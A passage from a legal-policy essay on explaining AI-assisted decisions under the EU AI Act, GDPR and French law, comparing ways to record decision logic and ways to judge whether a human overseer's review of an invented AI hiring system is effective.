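AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the equivalent right in the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. This is probably right for fully automated decisions, where the GDPR right takes precedence under Article 86(3). The GDPR right already applies, controllers normally have one month to respond, and fines for infringements can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

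Article 86 adds more for systems that advise a person. The GDPR grants the right to information about the logic "at least" for the automated decisions in Article 22. According to Evans and colleagues, this wording could extend the right to other decisions, but they knew of no case in which anyone had applied it that way. If a recruiter reads each application and really makes the decision, Article 15(1)(h) therefore probably doesn't apply, but Article 86 still covers a decision based on the system's output.

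An employer that receives a request must therefore know what its recruiter did to tell which right the applicant has. If the recruiter considered the application herself, the employer must explain her decision. If she merely confirmed the output, the employer must explain the output and may also have infringed Article 22. Workers on digital platforms, such as delivery riders, have a separate right to an explanation and human review under Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive.

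### The French rule on public algorithms

France's Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, went further than the EU rules in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. Parliament had allowed administrations to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm, subject to certain safeguards. The Council upheld that provision, partly because the administration had to control the algorithm and how it changes. The administration must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm was applied to their case.

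The Council concluded that an administration may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and approval. A language model whose parameters stay fixed does not revise its rules while it processes applications, so this ban probably doesn't cover it. The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle. A town council that let a language model decide on applications for housing aid, and kept only the reasons the model wrote, could not explain in detail how the model had treated any application. It would have to use a different system or have an official make the decisions.

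The Council ruled on public algorithms again in decision 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020. French universities use local algorithms to help sort applications from Parcoursup, the national admissions platform. UNEF, a students' union, objected that the law gave outsiders no access to these algorithms. The Council noted that a university may not base its decision on an algorithm alone, because a committee has to assess each application. It did not demand the detailed explanation it had required in 2018. Rejected candidates could already ask for the criteria and the educational reasons for the decision. The Council added that each university must publish its criteria after the admissions round and state how far it used algorithms.

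In decision 2023-850 DC, on software that analyses camera footage at the Paris Olympics, the Council approved of people keeping permanent control of the algorithms and any changes to them. This repeats the 2018 requirement of control. The detailed duty to explain did not apply, because the software only alerted staff and took no decisions about individuals.

French constitutional law therefore demands the most when no human decides. Ordinary French law adds some protection when an official was involved. Under the Code of Relations between the Public and the Administration, a person can ask about any individual decision based on algorithmic processing. The administration must then disclose how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used and where they came from, and which parameters and weights it applied to that person's situation. An administration can easily do this for a scorecard,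 but if it uses a language model, it has no such list of weights to disclose. None of these French rules binds a private employer.

### What each rule requires

| Rule | What it requires | Who must do it, and for whom | Does it cover the reasons for a single decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Documentation of the general logic, design choices and tests | Provider, for authorities and certification bodies | No |
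| AI Act, Article 12(1) and (2) | A system that can automatically log relevant events | Provider, for its own monitoring, the deployer's and that of authorities | No |
| AI Act, Article 12(3) | Times of use, database, matching input and names of verifiers | Provider of a remote biometric identification system | No, it shows who verified a match but not why |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Keeping the logs for at least six months | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | No |
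| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer, for the affected person on request | Yes for the deployer's decision; for the output, only if the decision rested on it |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), after C-634/21 and C-203/22 | Explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Controller, for the person concerned on request | Yes, if the decision was solely automated or the score largely determined it |
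| French decision 2018-765 DC | Control of the algorithm and a detailed, intelligible explanation | Administration, for the person concerned | Yes, if the decision was solely automated |
| French administrative code | Contribution of the algorithm, data, parameters and weights | Administration, for the person concerned on request | Yes, even if an official was involved |

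## Whether to record the decision logic separately

An employer may have to explain a rejection months after its recruiter made it, but the AI Act does not expressly require anyone to record the reasons at the time. Does effective oversight need a record of the decision logic that does not come from the model, in addition to what the law lists?

Decision logic means the rules, criteria, thresholds and human steps that turn inputs and outputs into a decision about a person. In the invented hiring case, the language model turns an application into a score, the provider's software labels a score of 60 or more "interview", and the recruiter applies the employer's criteria and decides. People chose the threshold and the criteria, so they can record both exactly, and the recruiter can note her reasons. Nobody wrote the model's scoring method, and much of the disagreement about separate records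 is about whether anyone can record it.

Explaining an output is also different from reconstructing a decision. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response by the Spanish trade association AEPROSER to a Financial Stability Board consultation, uses "reconstructibility" for the ability to recover the links between data, model, output, human action and the person responsible. An employer could recover all of these links for application 417 and still be unable to explain why it scored 41.

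### The case for a separate record

A model's explanation of its own output can change when someone asks for it again. The recruiter might see "little experience with budgets" in March, then get a missing licence as the reason when the applicant complains in June. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a paper on verifying AI agents, reports that agents writing code reproduced their output exactly, while agents writing prose varied their wording. The paper therefore accepts prose as reproduced if it scores at least 0.10 on a measure of matching characters. But texts from different providers' models scored 0.114 on average, so this threshold could hardly distinguish a model's repeated explanation from another model's, although the paper claims that it can.

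The employer can avoid this problem by saving the paragraph when the recruiter sees it. So the argument is a stronger reason to keep records at the time than to keep a separate account of the logic.

What the overseer saw is even harder to recover later. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026) describes a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Phiri asks whether the hospital could show, six months later, what she saw, which model version produced the recommendation, and whether she could still intervene. Royce Priem replies in the same discussion that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision, and no later documentation can restore them. The discussion took place on a European Commission website and is not official guidance, but the point holds in the hiring case. If the provider redesigns the screen in April, nobody can establish in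 June whether the recruiter saw a warning about foreign diplomas in March.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) recommends recording a model's inputs and outputs, as well as what the system showed its users and how. It treats recording what actually happens as essential because daily practice often differs from written procedure. For example, an employer's policy that recruiters read every application is not evidence that a recruiter read a particular application.

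A click does not prove much either. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a record can answer a yes-or-no question about particular events only if it classifies the events in the terms of the legal question and includes the relation between them on which the answer depends. For example, whether a human was able to intervene depends on whether someone had the authority and enough time to do so at the moment of decision, but a plain log shows only that an action took place.

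In the invented log, user 7 confirmed the rejection of application 417 at 14:02:43. To decide whether she could have intervened, an inspector must know whether she had the right to reverse rejections and whether the system had already emailed the rejection to the applicant. If it had sent the email at 14:02:20, her click would have come too late, but these log entries would look the same.

Janssen bases his argument for such a record on Article 14. He argues that if a record does not show whether a human could intervene, an employer cannot use it to show that effective oversight was possible. He does not claim that Article 12 requires such a record, and he accepts that a plain log may satisfy at least part of the logging duty. He also does not claim that a record with the right contents is sufficient, since it may still be false or incomplete.

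This argument is hard to fault, partly because it claims little more than that a record cannot answer a question about facts it leaves out. Janssen mentions this objection himself and proposes an experiment in which three expert panels would try to answer the same questions from records of increasing detail. He had not run it when he published the report in July 2026. He also excludes fairness, non-discrimination and explainability, because they are not yes-or-no facts about specific events. His criterion therefore supports recording whether the recruiter could intervene, but not why the model gave a score of 41.

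Oversight can also happen without leaving evidence. A recruiter can read every application carefully and catch most of the wrong rejections without writing anything down. She needs a record only when someone else has to judge or explain her work, but in hiring that could nearly always happen, because any rejected applicant may complain.

Some of the decision logic comes from people the recruiter never meets. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a chronological record that links technical changes to the people who approved them. In one scenario, a bank's AI assistant recommends a mortgage that the bank later finds unsuitable for the customer. To find out which model version and prompt were in use and who approved them, investigators have to search through configuration files, software logs and emails. The proposed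 audit trail would record each approval with the person responsible, the reasons, the scope and any conditions.

In the hiring case, the trail would include the provider's reasons for setting the threshold at 60 and the employer's decision to use the system for a new type of job. The model cannot supply this information, because people made both decisions outside it. Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small software library to show that such a trail is feasible. They accept that a trail can show the order of events but not that one event caused another.

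English administrative law gives a reason to record the process without explaining the model. According to Cobbe and colleagues, courts generally review how a public body reached a decision, not whether the decision was right. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but they must consider all relevant information and disregard anything irrelevant. Cobbe and colleagues think a reviewer can check this for an automated decision by examining the factors the designers selected, the training data and the inputs, without understanding how the model works. They want to apply this approach, but not the public-sector standards, to private companies too.

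Their approach suits a scorecard, whose four lines are the only factors that can affect the score. A language model receives the whole CV, including the applicant's name and the two-year gap. A list of the model's inputs shows that it had irrelevant information, but not whether that information affected the score. To find that out, the employer still needs experiments such as the name test.

### The case against

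Article 12 requires systems to automatically log events, not reasons. That does not settle what records an employer needs to judge its recruiters, although an employer could argue that the legislator considered which records were necessary and required no others. Some lawyers may also read the article as requiring more than a log of events. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) reports that when legal experts assessed documentation against the Act, the main weakness under Article 12 was a frequent failure to log intermediate decision steps. This is weak evidence, because a language model wrote that summary of the experts' comments.

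The model's scoring may have no separate logic to write down, because none of a language model's billions of parameters is a rule such as "reject applicants without budget experience". A complete record of the method would be a copy of the model, which the recruiter could not read.

The provider could still write rules that describe what the model usually does. But Rudin's objection to explanations of black boxes applies to these rules too. They may be wrong in some cases, and in others they may give the right result for a different reason from the model's. The rules can therefore be as unfaithful as the model's explanation of itself, and people may trust them more because they look like official policy.

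The provider avoids this problem only if the written rules determine the decision. The threshold of 60 does, because the software compares every score with it, but a rule sheet someone wrote after studying the model's recommendations does not.

The recruiter's own reasons may also be rationalisations. She may reject an applicant in a few seconds and then look for a respectable reason, or copy one from the model's paragraph. Solozobov (2026) proposes detailed decision records in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* but concedes that they cannot distinguish a substantive override from a ceremonial one. Mototsugu Shiraki, another participant in the *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* discussion, warns that people can easily rewrite a rationale afterwards to fit the outcome.

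Recording the recruiter's judgement earlier would help. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-evaluation tool that requires reviewers to complete their own assessment before they see the AI's. The tool then displays the two side by side and logs the reviewers' comments. If the recruiter first writes "interview" and changes it to "reject" after seeing the output, the employer has evidence that the system influenced her. Her stated reasons may still be incomplete. But if she writes that the post requires a licence and the CV shows none, anyone can check both claims, whether or not they were her real reasons.

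Keeping records also costs money and puts privacy at risk. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything can require vast storage and leave reviewers with more material than they can use. The records may reveal personal information if they leak, or attract interest from law enforcement. Ojewale and colleagues say that logs should not become an excuse for monitoring workers. An employer could easily use the times in a decision record to press recruiters to work faster.

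To limit the personal data in logs, Ojewale and colleagues suggest storing hashes and redacted summaries. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. However, Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents* that a hash can help detect a change, but explaining the change requires the content. The employer can keep one copy of the application in the applicant's file, store only its hash in other records, and delete the copy when the period for legal claims ends.

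The objections show that demanding the model's scoring logic in writing makes little sense. They are much weaker against recording the criteria, the threshold, what the recruiter saw and why she decided as she did. Others need that information to check her oversight, and the model cannot reliably supply it. To understand the scoring itself, the employer needs to run experiments or use a system that works differently.

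### Keeping only the event log

The simplest design is to keep only the event log. Software can make it hard to alter the log unnoticed by giving each entry a hash calculated from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, recalculating the hashes from that entry onward no longer gives the recorded values.

This protects the log's integrity but doesn't make its contents true. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose signing records of what AI agents do when they write software. Both work for JFrog, a software company, and they describe a design but report no results from using it. They explain that a valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has changed it, but not that the record is true or includes every relevant fact. For example, even if nobody has altered an entry saying that user 7 confirmed a rejection, the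 entry isn't evidence that she read the application.

A log can also contain a recommendation the model never made. In Khatchadourian's experiments, if the software could not find a valid decision in a model's reply, it recorded a default such as "investigate". The logs did not distinguish these defaults from the model's own decisions. If a hiring system recorded unreadable replies as "reject", an applicant could lose an interview because of a formatting error, and nobody could tell from the log.

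A log is much more useful when it is well organised. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 records from a system that develops financial strategies, using a language model as the auditor to search for specific pieces of evidence. When the files were organised by stage and linked to each other, the model found all the evidence, and the researchers could reconstruct the decisions in all 44 runs. The model found 43.2% of the evidence when the same files were unorganised and 27.6% when it had only the final files, and the researchers could not reconstruct any run in either case. A human inspector might do better, but the employer should at least give the application, the output and the recruiter's decision a common reference number.

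### Keeping a decision record

A decision record is made at the time of one decision and holds what the overseer saw, the output, the logic applied and the overseer's reasons. Suppose a recruiter is reviewing application 583 for a post where the employer requires a licence and at least three years' experience, and considers budget experience desirable.

| Field | Entry | Who enters it |
|---|---|---|
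| Application | No. 583, with the hash of the stored copy | Software |
| Overseer | User 7, who may reverse any recommendation without approval | Software |
| Judgement before seeing the output | 10:14: "Interview. Four years' experience, holds the licence." | Recruiter |
| Output | "Reject", score 52, threshold 60, model version 3.2, prompt version 9 | Software |
| Shown with the output | The model's text "little experience with budgets", two passages from the CV, no warnings | Software |
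| Criteria in force | Version 4: three years' experience and a licence required, budget experience desirable | Software |
| Decision | 10:19: interview, overriding the output | Recruiter |
| Reasons | "Meets both requirements. Can learn budgeting here. The gap in the CV is not one of our criteria." | Recruiter |
| Could she still change the outcome? | Yes, the system sends no letters before 17:00 | Software |
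| Not established | Why the model gave a score of 52 | Software |

The employer can explain this decision without relying on the model's paragraph. An inspector can compare the recruiter's reasons with the CV and the criteria, and see that she had the authority and time to override. The recruiter does not write that the gap was parental leave, because her decision does not depend on it and the employer should not store such information without a reason.

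The software can fill in most of the record. If the recruiter's part takes two minutes per record, 1,000 records will take her about 33 hours, on top of the 83 hours she needs to read the applications at five minutes each. Solozobov's scheme allows for light, sampled and full records. The employer could ask for a one-line reason for every decision and a full record for a random 200 applications. At 20 seconds per line and two minutes per full record, the recruiter would then spend a little over 12 hours on records.

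The software should choose those 200 applications before the recruiter decides. If she had to write a full explanation only when she overrode the system, confirming its output could save her several minutes each time. Over a thousand applications, this could make her less willing to override the system and so weaken the oversight that the record was meant to support.

### Replaying a fixed model version

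In a replay, the employer runs the system again under the original conditions and compares the result with what it saved:

1. When the system makes a recommendation, save the application, the full prompt, the model version, the settings and any outside information it used.
2. Run the same version on the same material several times.
3. Compare the new recommendations with the original.
4. Change one detail, such as the gap in the CV, and repeat the runs.

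This design lets the employer investigate the model's scoring without asking the model to explain it, for example by rerunning application 417 without the gap. The employer can do this even if nobody suspected the gap when the recruiter made her decision.

But a language model may give different outputs for the same input even at "temperature zero", a setting that makes it always choose the most likely next token. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that providers process several users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the calculations. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text may then differ. Fixing the random seed, the starting number for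 random choices, does not prevent this.

Engineers can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced it to batching, and the lab's developers wrote software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a small model using this software produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but the system processed about 61.5% less text in the same time. Another project applies such controls only to requests that need them. The slower speed should be acceptable for a hiring system that handles 1,000 applications, but a provider that serves millions of users may not offer this option.

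The employer also needs access to the old model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may change a model without notice while keeping its name. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) observes that financial institutions must be able to reproduce AI-driven decisions for regulators months or years later. An employer with similar needs can store its own copy of an open-weight model. Otherwise, it needs a contract that guarantees a fixed version for as long as an applicant can bring a claim.

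Khatchadourian measured how often repeated runs agree, using 2,957 runs on two invented financial tasks and models from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the model and the task, all runs of a case produced the same recorded decision in 64% to 100% of cases. Locally run models did well even though they faced a harder test, with eight runs per case instead of three. A system that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has about a 73% chance of giving the same answer in all three runs, but only about a 43% chance over eight. The local models ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, while the Claude models used their provider's default settings, so the settings may explain part of the difference.

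Runs that reach the same decision can also behave differently along the way. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision in 84% of cases but used its tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, all three runs put a faulty record in quarantine, but only one called a tool to alert a human. If a hiring system can look up an applicant's online profile, the employer should therefore save what the system found, because the profile may change before a replay.

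Even a perfect replay can rerun only the model, not the recruiter's judgement. Solozobov also points out that reproducing a decision does not show that the process was appropriate. For example, a system may reject people because of career gaps every time it is run.

### Extracting facts and applying written rules

A provider can also limit the language model to finding facts and let ordinary software apply written rules. For the invented post, the system would work like this:

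1. The model reads the application and fills in two fields, "years of experience" and "licence", with the passages that support each answer.
2. The software recommends an interview if the applicant has at least three years' experience and a licence.
3. If the model finds that either requirement is not met, the software recommends rejection.
4. If the application is unclear, the software sends it to the recruiter without a recommendation.

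The record for a rejection might then read "experience: two years; licence: yes; rule: at least three years and a licence". This accurately shows how the software got from the facts to its recommendation, because the software applied only that rule. The gap in the CV cannot count against the applicant under the rule, but it might cause the model to miscount her years of experience.

Solozobov divides the information that documents a decision into six groups and compares how much of it different kinds of system can supply. Rule-based systems supply five of the six groups by design, systems that combine machine learning with rules supply some, and machine learning with human oversight supplies few. AI agents that divide a task among themselves cannot fully supply any. Solozobov devised the scheme himself and ran no experiments, but the ranking is plausible. The employer can also rerun the rules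 on the saved facts and get exactly the same result, even if the model's output varies. *Reliable Before Profitable* used a similar method, reconstructing decisions from a language model's saved proposal without asking the model for a new one.

The weakness is that correct rules give wrong results when the facts are wrong. Suppose the model extracts each fact correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent. Both facts are then correct in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of applications, so about 98 in 1,000 contain at least one error. With ten facts, all would be correct in only about 60% of applications.

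These errors mostly harm people who meet the requirements. The system rejects an applicant who has both the experience and the licence if the model gets either one wrong, which happens 9.75% of the time. An applicant who lacks only the licence gets an interview if the model wrongly finds a licence and correctly reads her experience, which happens 4.75% of the time. If 200 of the 1,000 applicants meet both requirements, the system wrongly rejects 19 or 20 of them. This number is not directly comparable with the original system's 40 wrong rejections, because someone who meets both requirements may still be unsuitable for the job.

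The recruiter can at least find these errors more easily. She could check two facts in each of about 800 rejections. At one minute each, this would take a little over 13 hours, compared with 60 hours to read the 720 applications that the original system rejected. She should still read the whole CV when the model reports that something is missing.

The two kinds of error may not be independent. If the same scanned CVs or foreign licences cause both, fewer applications will be affected, perhaps as few as 50 of the 1,000, but the errors will be concentrated in particular groups, which could be a worse problem. The provider therefore needs to test the extraction separately for those groups.

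Some facts also require judgement. "Has a licence" is usually clear, but "has relevant experience" depends on which jobs count as relevant. If the model decides that, part of the decision logic is back inside the model. Kainan and Hershman describe a similar limit in software development, where written rules can check whether someone recorded a human review, but not whether a code change met a requirement written in prose. The employer can list the jobs that count or let the recruiter decide.

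Written rules are not necessarily fair either. A three-year requirement may disadvantage people who took career breaks, though applicants can at least see and contest it.

### Which design suits which use

The table compares the four designs. High-risk systems need an event log anyway, so in practice the other three designs add to it.

| Design | What a reviewer can establish | What remains unknown | Where it is suitable |
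|---|---|---|---|
| Event log only | Which version ran, its output and when someone acted | What the overseer saw and why she agreed | Uses with small, reversible errors, such as sending enquiries to the right department |
| Decision record | What the overseer saw, the criteria and her stated reasons | Why the model gave its output, and whether her reasons were the real ones | Decisions that need judgement, such as specialist hiring or medical diagnosis |
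| Replay | Whether the output repeats and which changes reverse it | What the overseer did and whether the process was appropriate | Disputed outputs and bias tests, if the model version remains available |
| Extracted facts and written rules | Which facts and rule produced the result | Why the model misread a fact | Decisions with a few clear criteria, such as eligibility for a benefit |

The employer in the hiring case could combine these designs by using written rules for the experience and licence requirements, then having the recruiter judge the remaining applicants and keep decision records. If a language model also scores those applicants, the employer should keep that version of the model available for replay. An employer that can add only one design to the event log should probably choose the decision record for this work, because it can still test a stored model after a complaint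 but can't find out what the recruiter saw unless someone recorded it at the time.

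## Judging whether the oversight is effective

Suppose an inspector visits the employer in the invented hiring case. The employer names the recruiter as its overseer, shows the screen with its paragraph of reasons, and hands over a log in which she has confirmed nearly every rejection. All of this evidence could be the same whether she reads every application or none, so the inspector has to find out whether she could have stopped a wrong rejection and whether she had any reason to.

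### The conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. In their view, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- She has causal power, which means that she can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- She has epistemic access, so she knows enough to see that something is wrong and which action would help.
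- She has self-control, so she can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or too bored to pay attention, cannot.
- She has fitting intentions, which means that she wants to reduce the risk.

All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough in a given workplace. They find the first three reflected in Articles 14 and 26(2) of the AI Act, but hardly anything equivalent to fitting intentions, because the Act regulates people's actions rather than their intentions. An inspector who checks Article 14 point by point could therefore miss fitting intentions, the condition that a badly chosen performance target most easily undermines.

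The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that checks how EU institutions use personal data, approaches the subject from the opposite direction. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which does not claim to interpret the law, it describes twelve assumptions that often turn out to be false:

- Two concern the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand over to a person when it meets others.
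- Seven concern people and systems together: that automation does not influence human judgement, that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it, that the overseer has the authority to decide, that people and machines do better together, that she has the means to override, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects.
- Three concern the overseers: that they know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that they have fitting intentions.

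An inspector can turn both lists into four checks.

| Check | What to ask for | Warning sign in the invented hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Hours on the rota, number of outputs, times in the log | The recruiter has 12 hours for 720 rejections |
| Authority | The last ten overrides, and what happened to each applicant | Her manager reversed four of them |
| Information | Her own explanation of three recommendations | She does not know what score leads to an interview |
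| Incentives | Targets, bonuses and the steps needed to override | Her bonus depends on how quickly she fills posts |

### Time

The first check is to multiply the number of rejections by the time needed to review each one. If the recruiter needs five minutes to read an application, one to compare the model's claims with the CV and two to write down her own reasons, each rejection takes eight minutes. The 720 rejections then take 96 hours, or nearly two and a half working weeks. At 30 seconds each, they take six hours. If the rota gives her 12 hours, she has one minute per rejection, however good the screen is.

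She could instead spend those 12 hours reviewing 90 rejections properly. If she chose them at random, they would include about 5 of the 40 wrong ones. If she chose them from the 220 rejections with lower calibrated confidence, they would include about 14. Either way, nobody would read the other 630 applications. The EDPS recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were deciding alone, and this is the right way to treat its decisions on those 630.

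The times in the log are also useful evidence, though short intervals show more than long ones. If the recruiter confirmed two rejections three seconds apart, she did not read the second application in between. A ten-minute gap doesn't show that she read it, because she may have been on the phone. Quick decisions are not always careless, since a missing compulsory licence takes only seconds to notice. The inspector should open the applications that she confirmed fastest and check whether each contains something that could justify a decision within seconds.

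Comparing the first hour of a recruiter's day with the last can reveal a lack of what Sterz calls self-control. The EDPS recalls the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver was watching a television programme. The investigators criticised the driver's distraction, but also Uber for not doing enough to keep her attention on the road. A recruiter who confirms rejections for seven hours without a break has a similar problem staying attentive.

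Without the system, the recruiter would need seven minutes per application to read it and record her reasons, or about 117 hours for all 1,000. With the system, she needs eight minutes, or about 133 hours, because she also has to check what the model wrote. The employer therefore cannot claim both that the system saves her time and that she reviews every output this carefully. It may have another good reason to use the system, for example that she finds more suitable applicants with it, but it should have evidence of that.

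### Authority

Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but according to the EDPS they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to change it. The EDPS also says some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An inspector who checked only whether advisers could override the algorithm would have missed these problems.

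Sterz and colleagues call an option that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option". To find one, the inspector can ask the recruiter to override a rejection in a test copy of the system, then check whether the applicant receives an invitation or another program sends the rejection letter anyway. The inspector can also check past overrides to see whether managers reversed them. If the recruiter invited ten applicants against the system's advice and four of them never got an interview, someone else has the final say.

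As with decision records, confirming and overriding should take about the same effort. Sterz and colleagues add that an overseer who has to report only her overrides may not override whenever she doubts she can justify it, although having to give reasons can also make people more attentive.

### Information

The explanation screen is the weakest of the employer's three pieces of evidence. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for described patients. Wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices significantly less accurate. The EDPS still recommends explanations as one measure among several, and for decisions that are hard to judge independently, it prefers models that people can understand directly.

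The inspector learns more by choosing three past rejections and asking the recruiter what each one meant. The recruiter should be able to say what the system predicts, how often it is wrong and whether the application falls outside the conditions the provider tested. She also needs to see the input the system received. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) mentions only the output, although understanding the input can be just as important. If the software failed to read the second page of a scanned CV, the recruiter can discover this only by comparing the original with the text that reached the model.

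A system that has failed to process half of a CV may still recommend rejection with confidence. The EDPS warns against expecting a system to detect such cases and refer them to a person unless it has been built to do so. The inspector can test for this by submitting a blank page, a CV in Finnish and an application for a different kind of job, and seeing what appears on the screen.

### Incentives

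Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with what welfare recipients had declared and sent them debt notices. Employees were supposed to review the notices and had the power to stop wrong ones. In the EDPS's account, many employees passed notices on without proper review because management set targets for the number of notices, not their accuracy.

In hiring, a recruiter can have an incentive to agree with the system even without such a target. If she invites an unsuitable person against the system's advice, her manager hears about the wasted interview, but if she confirms a wrong rejection, the applicant goes away and probably nobody in the company learns of the mistake. The inspector should therefore ask her, without her manager in the room, what happened after her last bad override.

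Reviewers who are bored or paid by the piece may hand their work to another AI. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a press report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading. A recruiter with 30 seconds per application might likewise ask a chatbot whether the rejection looks right, and the log would show only her confirmation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes fitting intentions more likely, which is plausible and probably cheaper than monitoring overseers.

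### What an override rate shows

The share of outputs that an overseer overrides is easy to calculate from a log, so inspectors will be tempted to rely on it. It depends on three things:

$$\text{override rate} = eH + (1-e)F$$

Here *e* is the share of rejections that are wrong. As before, *H* is the share of wrong rejections that the recruiter overrides, and *F* is the share of right ones. The log gives only the override rate on the left side, and very different combinations of *e*, *H* and *F* can produce the same rate, as the invented case shows.

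| Wrong rejections among 720 | Recruiter | Overrides | Wrong rejections that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Confirms everything | 0 | 40 |
| 40 | Makes no mistakes | 40 (5.6%) | 0 |
| 40 | Overrides 60% of wrong and 10% of right rejections | 92 (12.8%) | 16 |
| 40 | Overrides 92 at random | 92 (12.8%) | About 35 |
| 4 | Makes no mistakes | 4 (0.6%) | 0 |

Four overrides in 720 would be a perfect result with the more accurate system in the last row, but with the employer's current system they would leave at least 36 suitable people rejected. The inspector therefore can't tell whether an override rate near zero reflects carelessness or good work without knowing how often the system is wrong.

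The EDPS reports that an audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS rightly says that this raises questions about how independent their judgement was. But if 95% of the recommendations were right, officers who made no mistakes would have followed them just as often. If only 80% were right, officers accepted at least 15 wrong recommendations in every 100 cases.

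A high override rate is no better as evidence of effective oversight. Green (2021) reports in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that judges in several parts of the United States often override a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, so more people are detained before trial. He also notes that European and British data protection authorities have warned that decisions may count as automated if people agree with the system too often. An employer could respond to such a warning by setting a minimum override rate, which its recruiters could meet by overriding at random.

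To estimate *e*, the employer can have a second recruiter judge a random 100 of the confirmed rejections without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. If 36 of the 716 are wrong, she should find about 5. At seven minutes each, the work takes a little under 12 hours, and a result of 5 in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. The sample would also include only about 8 applicants with foreign diplomas, so the employer should sample that group separately. As the EDPS points out, sampling usually finds errors only after they have done harm and doesn't help people outside the sample. It can measure oversight but is a poor substitute for it. The employer can estimate *H* and *F* with a test that mixes planted errors with correct rejections.

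### Deciding and correcting

The inspector should also ask what happens to an application if the recruiter does nothing. If it waits for her, she is a necessary part of the decision. If the system sends the rejection at 17:00 unless she stops it, the decision happens without her and she can only correct it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

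In their view, human oversight belongs to the second role. An overseer must be prepared and able to monitor the process from outside and intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risks. Someone who has to click to approve a decision is part of the process even if she never thinks about what she is approving, so her presence is not evidence of oversight. A well-prepared person who can step in may protect applicants better than one who has to approve everything.

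But the employer in the hiring case can't simply move its recruiter to the second role. If rejections went out by default, they would be the kind of solely automated decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. Under Article 14, decision-makers are also supposed to oversee the systems that advise them, since its point on automation bias mentions recommendations for human decisions. Baum and Laux do not set out to interpret the Act's terms. They accept that one person can hold both roles, and regard the overlap as a design problem that someone has to deal with.

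Sterz and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a hiring example. A human resources manager must invite the best candidates and prevent unfair treatment. If she can only correct an unfair result by inviting people who look less suitable, she has to neglect one of these tasks. Long use of a system can also weaken an overseer's independence. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that it shapes how she perceives risk, even when she overrides it. A recruiter who has seen thousands of a hiring system's recommendations may come to regard a CV gap as a bad sign without noticing that she learned this from the system.

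They mainly propose adding a layer of oversight elsewhere in the organisation. Someone who does not have to fill posts could compare rejection rates between groups every month and would see a pattern that no single application reveals. They also suggest showing the decision-maker where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Neither measure makes her independent, but the first does not depend on her independence.

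### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green thinks that checks on overseers start too late. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. Most research suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies also lead officials and the public to accept faulty algorithms in the belief that someone will catch the errors.

One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin Supreme Court judgment on COMPAS, the reoffending score that Rudin also criticises. The court allowed judges to consider the score as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

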